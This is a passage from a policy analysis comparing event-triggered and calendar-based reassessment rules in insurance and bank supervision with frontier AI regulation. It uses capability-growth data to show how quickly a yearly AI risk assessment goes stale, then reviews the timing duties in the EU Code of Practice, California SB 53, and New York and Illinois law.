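As a partial safeguard, the European Commission's regulation requires EU insurers to report any material changes in their risk profile over the financial year, even in years when they owe no full supervisory report. Insurers would have to report the 27 percent rise, but they might never have to report a risk that grows by 5 percent a year for a decade.

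Climate change is an example of drift of that kind, and the pressure on insurers to assess it came from supervisors, through guidance and follow-up. It did not become a significant change for insurers on any particular day, so EIOPA issued an opinion in April 2021 on how supervisors should deal with climate scenarios in the ORSA. EIOPA's *Public Statement on the Monitoring Exercise on the Use of Climate Change* (2025) reported significant progress in bringing climate risks into the assessment, but also important remaining problems of quality and comparability.

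### The test of 2020

Regulators are unlikely to see a much clearer case for an event trigger than COVID-19. Large US banks had based their 2020 capital plans on end-of-2019 figures, and the Federal Reserve had published the scenarios for its own stress test in February, before the pandemic reached most of the economy.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the pandemic declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | The World Health Organization declares a pandemic | 0 |
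| 5 April | Regular deadline for yearly capital plans | 25 |
| 25 June | Federal Reserve publishes its stress test results and orders new capital plans | 106 |
| 17 September | Federal Reserve publishes new scenarios | 190 |
| 2 November | New capital plans are due | 236 |
| 18 December | Federal Reserve publishes the results of a second stress test | 282 |

In June 2020 the Federal Reserve added an analysis of three possible pandemic recessions to its normal stress test results. The banks' main capital ratio fell from an average of 12.0 percent to between 9.5 and 7.7 percent, depending on the scenario. The Federal Reserve then ordered every large bank to resubmit its capital plan. It also stopped share buybacks for the third quarter and capped dividends, so the restrictions took effect months before the new plans arrived.

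The second test started from balance sheets at the end of June. It projected losses of more than $600 billion, with the average capital ratio falling from 12.2 to 9.6 percent in the harsher scenario, still well above the 4.5 percent minimum. Based on these results, the Federal Reserve allowed buybacks to resume in early 2021, within limits tied to the banks' recent profits.

For the industry as a whole, then, the supervisor triggered the new plans, although the rule also required each bank to resubmit within 30 days of finding a material change. Leaving this to the supervisor makes some sense when a shock hits every bank, because the Federal Reserve could give them all the same scenarios and compare the results. But the process was slow. New plans were due almost eight months after the pandemic declaration, and the banks waited most of that time for the scenarios they needed.

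The capital requirements didn't change. The Federal Reserve extended its deadline for deciding whether to recalculate the buffers to 31 March 2021, about five months after the new plans were due. The buffers it had set in 2020 stayed in force until the next regular ones replaced them in October 2021. The off-cycle exercise did inform the decisions on payouts, which was probably its more urgent use.

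In European insurance, each firm decided when to reassess, and there is less evidence of what firms did. A University of Münster (2020) list of legal developments during the pandemic includes a notice of 5 August 2020 from BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor. BaFin had analyzed insurers' ad hoc (off-cycle) ORSAs and concluded that firms' practice needed improvement. In a separate review of ORSA reports, BaFin listed the submission of ad hoc reports and the timeliness of the data among the weaknesses.

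Ireland's supervisor put more weight on continuous revision. The Central Bank of Ireland's *The Insurance Quarterly* (2020) told firms in September to keep checking whether their best estimates needed updating as claims came in and expert opinion on the pandemic developed. The following year it reviewed the ORSAs of its more important insurers, which the Central Bank of Ireland's *Insurance Newsletter* (2021) describes as a desk-based review of the reports that firms had provided. Such a review can find faults in the assessments insurers made more easily than it can identify assessments they should have made but didn't.

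EU-wide guidance came late, when EIOPA (2020) opened a consultation on 23 December. It stated that an off-cycle ORSA was called for if the pandemic had materially affected an insurer's risk profile. In response, the European actuaries' association, AAE (2021), asked how an insurer was supposed to tell whether its regular ORSA had failed to anticipate COVID-19, and whether it should check if its scenarios had included a pandemic or compare its past projections with what had happened.

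An ORSA looks ahead and tests bad scenarios, so an insurer that had already modelled a severe pandemic could argue that its assessment still held when one occurred. That argument is reasonable if the real pandemic stays close to the scenario. But the insurer may have modelled deaths and sickness without considering closed businesses, cancelled events or lawsuits over what its policies covered. A good test is whether a new assessment would lead the board to the same decisions as the old one.

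EIOPA's *Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the Context of COVID-19* (2021) gave examples of material changes but didn't settle the point. The examples included changes in market or credit risk, in underwriting results for the lines of business the pandemic hit hardest, and in business models or products. The final version was also less strict than the draft, under which insurers were to perform an off-cycle ORSA on any indication of a material impact that led to a significant change in risk profile. Instead, they had to assess on an ongoing basis whether they needed one.

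EIOPA published the statement on 19 July 2021, 16 months after the pandemic declaration. It remarked that most insurers should already have included the pandemic in their ORSA by then. Any insurer on a yearly cycle would have completed at least one regular assessment in that time. EIOPA did not say how many insurers had done an off-cycle assessment, so its statement doesn't show how often the trigger worked as intended.

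### A firm as judge of its own changes

The main objection to these triggers is that a firm judging itself has an incentive to find no significant change. Declaring one means extra work and awkward questions. For a large US bank, it can also mean restrictions on payouts and a higher capital requirement.

One commenter on the US rule told the Federal Reserve that linking a new plan to a recalculated buffer would discourage banks from resubmitting their plans. Others suggested separating the two, for instance by recalculating the buffer automatically from data that banks already report. That would have removed much of the incentive to avoid resubmitting, since the capital requirement would have changed either way. The Federal Reserve Board kept the link, reasoning that a change serious enough to require a new plan may mean the old buffer no longer fits the bank's risks. The Board decides whether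 to recalculate the buffer after a resubmission, so a new plan doesn't always lead to a new buffer.

The problem can arise even when managers act in good faith. Managers at Silicon Valley Bank changed their assumptions when their own measures showed too much risk, and they may well have believed the new assumptions. A word like "significant" gives people in that position wide discretion over which changes count.

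Supervisors' power to demand a new assessment themselves depends on the regime. The Federal Reserve has explicit power to order a new capital plan on listed grounds, and it receives detailed data from the banks every quarter. EU supervisors can make an insurer justify its view of what is material, and the 2021 statement encourages insurers to discuss with them whether an off-cycle ORSA is necessary. The NAIC's Model Act gives commissioners weaker powers. They have explicit authority to order an ORSA mainly from exempt insurers, and for insurers already covered, the Act mostly gives them access to documents.

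Even a strong power is useful only if the supervisor knows that something has happened. That was easy in 2020, because everyone knew about the pandemic. But people inside a firm can see a weaker reinsurance contract or a gradual move into riskier bonds long before it shows up in regulatory data. Supervisors are therefore well placed to correct a firm's judgment about shocks that everyone can see, but not about changes within a single firm, where that judgment matters most.

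EIOPA's requirement to write the triggers down in advance helps with this. Firms find it easier to be honest about what counts as significant before it happens, and outsiders can check a written condition more easily than a general impression. For example, a firm would find it much harder to explain away "spare capital has fallen by a quarter since the last ORSA" than "the risk profile has changed".

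A firm also has less reason to insist that nothing has changed if it has to redo only part of its assessment. EIOPA lets an insurer limit an off-cycle ORSA to the affected parts of its risk profile, and a US bank can reuse whatever in its old capital plan is still accurate.

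## How far frontier AI moves between two yearly assessments

The more often a frontier AI developer replaces its best model, and the more each new model can do, the less of the developer's assessment still holds after a year.

### How often the best model changes

Epoch AI, a research organization, publishes a dated list of AI models with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The table lists each model that beat its own company's best earlier score in the year to mid-August 2026, starting from the model that held the record in early August 2025.

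| Company | Model | Release date | Days since the company's last record | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – | 150.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 61 | 150.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 65 | 155.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 156.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 158.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 161.7 |
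| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | – | 144.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 | 146.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 | 150.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | 155.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 | 155.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | 157.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 | 162.5 |

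The median gap was about eight weeks at both companies. A risk assessment of GPT-5 written on its release date would have covered OpenAI's best model for two months. By the following April, the company had set five more records. Both companies have released more models since August. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI models up to GPT-6.2, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) mentions Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

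Published counts of AI releases vary a lot, mostly because people count different things. Epoch AI lists 15 new OpenAI models for the year to 13 August 2026. OpenAI often launches several versions together, so these came out on only nine dates. They have six new version numbers, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6. The median gap between version numbers, starting from GPT-5, is 52.5 days. At Anthropic, counting every numbered Claude model, including the smaller ones, shortens the median gap to 32 days.

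The choice of companies also matters. Across all developers, new models raised the highest ECI score seven times between the release of GPT-5 and that of Claude Fable 5, with a median gap of 47 days. One of those seven was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which a count limited to OpenAI and Anthropic would miss. Lists leave out models too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and neither is on Epoch AI's list. (METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.)

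Companies' record scores are a better guide to how far capabilities have moved than the number of models they release, because some new models score below earlier ones. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, scored ten points below GPT-5.4, which had come out 12 days earlier. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, both from July 2026, scored slightly below their companies' existing records. A weaker model can still add risk if it is cheap enough to reach many more people.

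### Faster progress since late 2024

The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Fourteen points is 70 percent of the gap between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI estimated the rate by fitting a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release. A second line, fitted to 10 record-setting non-reasoning models, rose by only 6 points a year.

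The index measures a year's progress better than it measures the gain from a single release. The 90 percent interval around a recent score typically extends about three points either way, or roughly eleven weeks of progress. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference too small to show which is more capable.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested in April whether the speed-up was real. It used four measures: the ECI, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the data before a cutoff date, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test. This guards against favoring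 curves that fit past results well but predict badly.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted them best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. Epoch AI also checked that more frequent releases alone didn't explain the result, by filling in the days between records with a straight line.

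The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers haven't focused on training models for those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results. Assessments of other abilities may go out of date more slowly.

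Companies also speed up at different times. In the ongoing thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) found that the slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a similar estimate by METR for Anthropic. METR thought that AI's help with research had probably caused much of the gain, while nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic began large-scale reasoning training later.

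Outsiders will struggle to settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. If the developer's pace can double, a reassessment interval based on the industry average may be much too long for that developer in some years, and outsiders may not know why.

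### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures capability in human working time. A model's *50 percent time horizon* is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. METR pays professionals to attempt many of its tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates the times for the rest. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve of roughly this form:

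chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*T*/*H*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *T* is the time a person needs for a task, *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the horizon, the value of *T* at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours. The model usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

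By this measure, GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes, GPT-5 about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 over five hours. Faisal reports that by November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

The estimated speed of the trend depends on the start date and the tasks used. METR found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. When METR enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (confidence interval 107 to 161). METR updated its results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

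*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and an error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. That uncertainty matters less for judging how quickly an assessment goes out of date, because the calculation depends on the doubling time, not the horizon.

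METR also can't test every model soon after release. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because staff have to set up the model, complete about 1,000 runs and check for cheating. As of its May 2026 update, METR listed three April models without a measured horizon: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR also warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because its tests included too few long tasks. The November suite has longer tasks, but most of the times humans need for them are estimates.

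Results on ordinary work look much weaker. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with data on the work that OpenAI and Google give their own models. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the real-world ones at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. A year-old assessment may therefore be less out of date for messy office work than the benchmark suggests.

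### A jump in OpenAI's pretraining

A third measure concerns an earlier stage of development. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and in later reinforcement learning the developer rewards it for good answers and completed tasks. *Pretraining loss*, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the pretrained model predicts text that it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability *p*<sub>i</sub> to the piece of text that actually comes next, then over *N* pieces

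loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>.

A lower loss means better predictions.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures and proposed loss as a basis for shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, a fall of 0.156 means the model's typical probability for the correct next piece of text rose by about 17 percent. The estimated speedup depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)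 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times.

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break matching the sevenfold speedup in February, according to Techkoll. AI progress as a whole may therefore not have sped up that much. METR suggests that models may also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written reasoning, so benchmark scores can rise while loss barely changes.

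gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler account of the break itself. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. On this account much of the jump is catching up, and the steep trend may not last. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and the two companies used different test data, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

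Loss leaves out much of what makes recent models capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 27 points. A supervisor who relied on loss would have seen almost nothing worth reassessing in those years, even though the ECI would have shown several significant changes. In 2026, however, loss would have given more reason to reassess than the ECI.

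### How stale a yearly assessment becomes

If a capability measure doubles every *d* days, then *t* days after an assessment's coverage date it has grown by a factor of

2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>.

The table applies this formula to METR's time horizon, using four of the doubling times above.

| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months | Average over the first year |
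|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Trend since 2019 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 130 days | Trend since 2023, rounded | 1.6 | 2.6 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 3.1 |
| 110 days | November 2026 update | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 3.9 |
| 89 days | Trend since 2024 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 17.2 | 71.1 | 5.7 |

If the frontier horizon doubles every 130 days, it grows sevenfold in the year after a report's coverage date. If a yearly report reaches its reader six months after that date, the horizon has already grown 2.6-fold. By the time the next report arrives, 18 months after the first one's coverage date, the horizon has grown 18.5-fold.

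The average over a cycle of *T* days, for a report that arrives without delay, is

(2<sup>*T*/*d*</sup> − 1) / ((*T*/*d*) ln 2),

which comes to about 3.1 for a year. A delay of *L* days multiplies this by 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>, so with a six-month delay the average is about 8. Cutting a month from the delay lowers the average by 15 percent, while cutting a month from a yearly interval lowers it by 10 percent. Faster delivery still helps more than a shorter interval, as it does for an insurer's ORSA, but by a smaller margin than when one looks only at the assessment's average age.

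METR's estimates of the doubling time imply yearly growth ranging from under 4-fold to over 17-fold. They all assume steady growth, an assumption that is safer over three months than over 18.

### Capability growth and risk

In a year of progress at the current rate, the time horizon grows sevenfold, while the ECI score rises by about 10 percent. The difference comes mostly from how the two scales work. Neither figure measures harm, so a sevenfold longer time horizon doesn't mean seven times the risk.

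Even on METR's scale, equal multiples of the time horizon can represent unequal improvements in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

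Risk can also stay flat for a long time and then rise quickly. Suppose a cyberattack takes an expert 40 hours. A model whose horizon grows sevenfold from 4 to 28 minutes is still far from managing it, but the same sevenfold growth from 20 to 140 hours might make the attack practical. The 50 percent success rate is also somewhat arbitrary for judging risk, since an attacker who can try a hundred times may need only one success, while one who mustn't get caught may need a much higher rate.

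METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which many harmful projects lack. Faisal reports that models did badly on METR's new judgment tasks, and that none of the AI evaluations the models designed was good enough for METR to use. Risk also depends on security, safeguards and access, which a developer can improve while its models become more capable.

Findings about what a model can't do are therefore the first to distrust in an old assessment, because they may stop being true of the developer's best model within months.

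### Measuring by the calendar or by the change

Control engineers also must choose whether to measure at fixed times or when something changes. *Event-based sampling* means measuring only when a predefined event occurs, such as a temperature leaving a set range. According to *ZeLiC and ZeChipC* (2019), it works well for signals that stay constant for a while and then change suddenly, but event-based systems are harder to build. Åström and Bernhardsson (2002), in *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems*, showed that for some simple systems it performs better than measuring at regular intervals.

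In the simplest case, the average squared error is only a third as large. This case is a quantity that wanders at random with no trend, so the variance of its movement grows by σ² a day. Between measurements, the best guess is the last measured value, and the error is how far the quantity has moved since then.

With a measurement every *h* days, the error variance rises linearly from zero to σ²*h* and returns to zero at each measurement, so its average is σ²*h*/2.

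Now suppose we measure the quantity whenever the error reaches a limit *a* in either direction. The error takes *a*²/σ² days on average to reach this limit. This method uses as many measurements as the fixed schedule when that average equals *h*, so *a*² = σ²*h*.

Under this rule the error starts at zero after each measurement and stays between −*a* and *a*. The share of time spent at each value is highest at zero and falls linearly to nothing at those limits. The average squared error is therefore *a*²/6, or σ²*h*/6, one third of σ²*h*/2. The event rule avoids measuring when the quantity has barely moved, and it measures early when the quantity moves a lot.

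The result assumes that someone can monitor the quantity continuously and without effort, since otherwise nobody would know when it reached the limit. That assumption fails for AI capabilities. METR needs at least a week or two to measure one model's horizon, and it would have to do all that work to find out whether a measurement was due. The measurement would also be uncertain, so a trigger set at a rise of three ECI points, for example, could easily fire because of measurement error alone.

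The factor of three also holds only if there is no trend. If a quantity grows by exactly *c* every day, it reaches a limit of *ch* after *h* days, so the event rule and the fixed schedule produce measurements on the same dates. Frontier capability has a strong upward trend. A fixed schedule can handle the steady part of that growth, while event triggers help with irregular changes, such as the arrival of reasoning models or a sudden improvement in pretraining.

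A developer can still approximate continuous monitoring with signals that are easy to collect. It knows when it finishes training or releases a model, and it can track pretraining loss during training. Kaplan says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. This makes it useful for deciding when to run fuller tests, though a trigger based on loss alone would have missed o3.

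## Timing rules in AI law

Lawmakers have started to combine frequent, light checks on AI models with less frequent full assessments. The most detailed example is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms from the most advanced capabilities. Signing the Code is one way to meet that duty, though it isn't conclusive proof of compliance, and developers that don't sign must comply another way.

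### From quick tests to full assessments in the EU Code

Under Measure 1.2, a developer runs quick, often automated evaluations throughout a model's life. The developer chooses the trigger points, which can depend on elapsed time, the computing power used in training so far, the stage of development, who has access, how much computing power the model uses to answer, or which tools the model has. A developer might test a model's hacking skills each time the computing power used in training doubles, and again before connecting the model to the internet. Worrying results should lead to a deeper assessment.

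The developer must describe and justify these trigger points in its *framework*, the company-wide document on how it manages systemic risk. It must also estimate in the framework when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. The estimate gives the AI Office, which supervises these developers for the European Commission, some warning of such a model.

At a minimum, the developer must complete a full assessment before placing a model on the EU market. The developer identifies the model's systemic risks, analyzes each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still holds. It records the findings in the Model Report, the risk document for that model.

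Measure 1.3 requires a developer to assess the framework itself every 12 months, counting from when it placed the model on the market. The developer must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". It must check whether it has followed the framework since the last assessment, and whether the framework suits the models it expects to build and use over the next 12 months. The wording leaves open whether an early assessment restarts the 12-month count.

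The Code's examples of such grounds include a serious incident or near miss involving the developer's own models "or similar models". One company's accident could therefore oblige its competitors to reassess their frameworks. The significant-change triggers in insurance and banking depend on the firm's risk profile, so a competitor's loss counts only if it changes that profile.

### When a Model Report needs an update

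A developer must update a Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". Measure 7.6 gives these examples:

- a condition that the developer listed in the report in advance has come about
- the model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially, for instance through further training
- people use the model in materially different ways, or build it into different products
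- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- the original tests have turned out to be a poor guide, or much better ones now exist

The advance list has the same purpose as EIOPA's requirement that insurers write down their triggers for an off-cycle ORSA.

The time allowed for the update depends on who caused the change. If the developer deliberately changes a model that is on the market, for example by adding a new tool, it must finish the new assessment and the update before releasing the change. In all other cases, such as when outsiders discover a new kind of misuse, the developer has no firm deadline, only "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for an update.

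A developer must also update its report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities, propensities (its behavioral tendencies) and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for every risk the developer has identified.

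At the current pace of releases, the six-month backstop will seldom apply to a leading developer's best model. A report on GPT-5 written on its release date would have been six months old on 7 February 2026. By then OpenAI had set three new records on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 may still have been "amongst" OpenAI's most capable models, but the Code doesn't specify how many models that covers. The backstop matters more for a developer that rarely releases models, or one that keeps adding to the same model.

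The second exception relies on a forecast. Suppose a developer skips an update because it plans to launch a better model in three weeks, but the launch is delayed by two months. Its latest report on the model people are using would be nearly nine months old by the launch. A careful developer would write the update once it knew about the delay, but the Code sets no deadline for doing so.

### Deadlines for telling the AI Office

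The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but the rule doesn't guarantee it any time to read the report before then. The developer must also provide updated reports and new or updated frameworks within five business days after confirming them.

Measure 7.7 lets a developer delay a Model Report or an update by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. The developer must also promptly supply an interim report with its case for accepting the risks. Fifteen business days is three weeks, more than a third of the eight weeks for which a model typically remains its maker's best. A supervisor could spend much of that period with the developer's conclusion but not all of the test results behind it.

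The Code requires much faster reports on serious incidents. The count starts when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Days to the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 |

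The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and files a final report within 60 days after that.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of its timing rules apply only to *large frontier developers*, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

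Such a developer must publish a framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The framework must cover what would prompt an update and how the developer decides whether it has modified a model "substantially" enough to need a new report. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. This gives the rules some force, but it also rewards vague wording, because a promise to reassess "when appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to reassess after every 10 percent increase in training compute.

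The model-level duty applies when a developer deploys a model and has no periodic deadline. A large developer must publish a transparency report, including summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. If it never substantially modifies the model, the report can stay unchanged for years, even if users find dangerous new applications.

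SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so using a model only inside the company doesn't trigger a transparency report. For internal use, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk. These summaries are due "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. The three-month default is half the EU Code's six-month backstop, but the statute doesn't define "reasonable", so a developer could propose six months or perhaps a year.

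The summaries cover "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, but the statute doesn't set how often a developer must make one, so a developer that makes few assessments has little to summarize. Ignoring the risk altogether would be a violation, because a developer's framework must describe how it assesses and manages risks from internal use. The public can't check how often a developer does this, because the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

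A developer has 15 days after discovering a *critical safety incident* to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California's law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review each year, from January 2027, whether definitions of terms such as "frontier model" still fit the technology. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the EU chapter recommended regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases.

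### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, like California's law, requires a yearly framework review and leaves developers to decide when they have substantially modified a model. It also requires transparency reports before deployment and periodic summaries of internal-use assessments, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes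 AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which California and New York do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The framework and audit duties start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the other provisions start in January 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. It is less clear whether reports on individual models start in 2027 or 2028, because they summarize assessments that developers make under their frameworks.

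The auditors will assess whether developers comply with the Act. That could include reviewing a developer's past decisions that a model hadn't changed enough to need a new report. None of the other state rules gives an outsider a regular chance to question those decisions. But a developer may have replaced its leading model five or six times by the time of a yearly audit, so the audit will do more to improve future decisions than to correct past ones.

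### Federal access before release

The US federal arrangement gives the government access to a model before its public release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) traces the arrangement to an executive order of June 2026. The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. It stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

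The government has, however, influenced when some models are available. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls this a licensing system in practice.

Thirty days is more than half of the typical gap between a leading developer's best models, so releases could slow noticeably if the government used the full period. Thirty days is also a maximum, so the government may get much less time. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials wouldn't disclose details of the framework, so outsiders can't tell what a developer has to submit or when a modified model needs another review.

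### The legal duties in December 2026

The EU and California rules are in force. New York's law and most of Illinois's law take effect on 1 January 2027. "Company" in the table means the duty covers the developer's practices as a whole.

| Duty | What is assessed | Calendar interval | Event trigger | Who judges the trigger | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: quick evaluations | Model | Only if the developer chooses one | Trigger points in the framework | Developer | At each trigger point | Yes, for signatories |
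| EU Code: full assessment and Model Report | Model | None | Placing on the market | Little to judge | By release; full report up to 15 business days later | Yes, for signatories |
| EU Code: Model Report update | Model | 6 months for the most capable models, with three exceptions | Case for acceptable risk materially undermined | Developer | Before release of a deliberate change, otherwise a reasonable time; then 5 business days to notify | Yes, for signatories |
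| EU Code: framework assessment | Company | 12 months | Adequacy or adherence materially undermined | Developer | Framework update without undue delay; then 5 business days to notify | Yes, for signatories |
| EU Code: incident report | Incident | Every 4 weeks until resolved | Serious incident | Developer | 2 to 15 days | Yes, for signatories |
| California: framework review | Company | 1 year | Criteria in the framework | Developer | 30 days to publish a material change | Yes |
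| California: transparency report | Model | None | New or substantially modified model | Developer | By deployment | Yes |
| California: internal-use summary | Company's use of its models | 3 months or another reasonable schedule | None | No trigger | As scheduled | Yes |
| California: incident report | Incident | None | Critical safety incident | Developer | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Yes |
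| New York: incident report | Incident | None | Critical safety incident | Developer | 72 hours | January 2027 |
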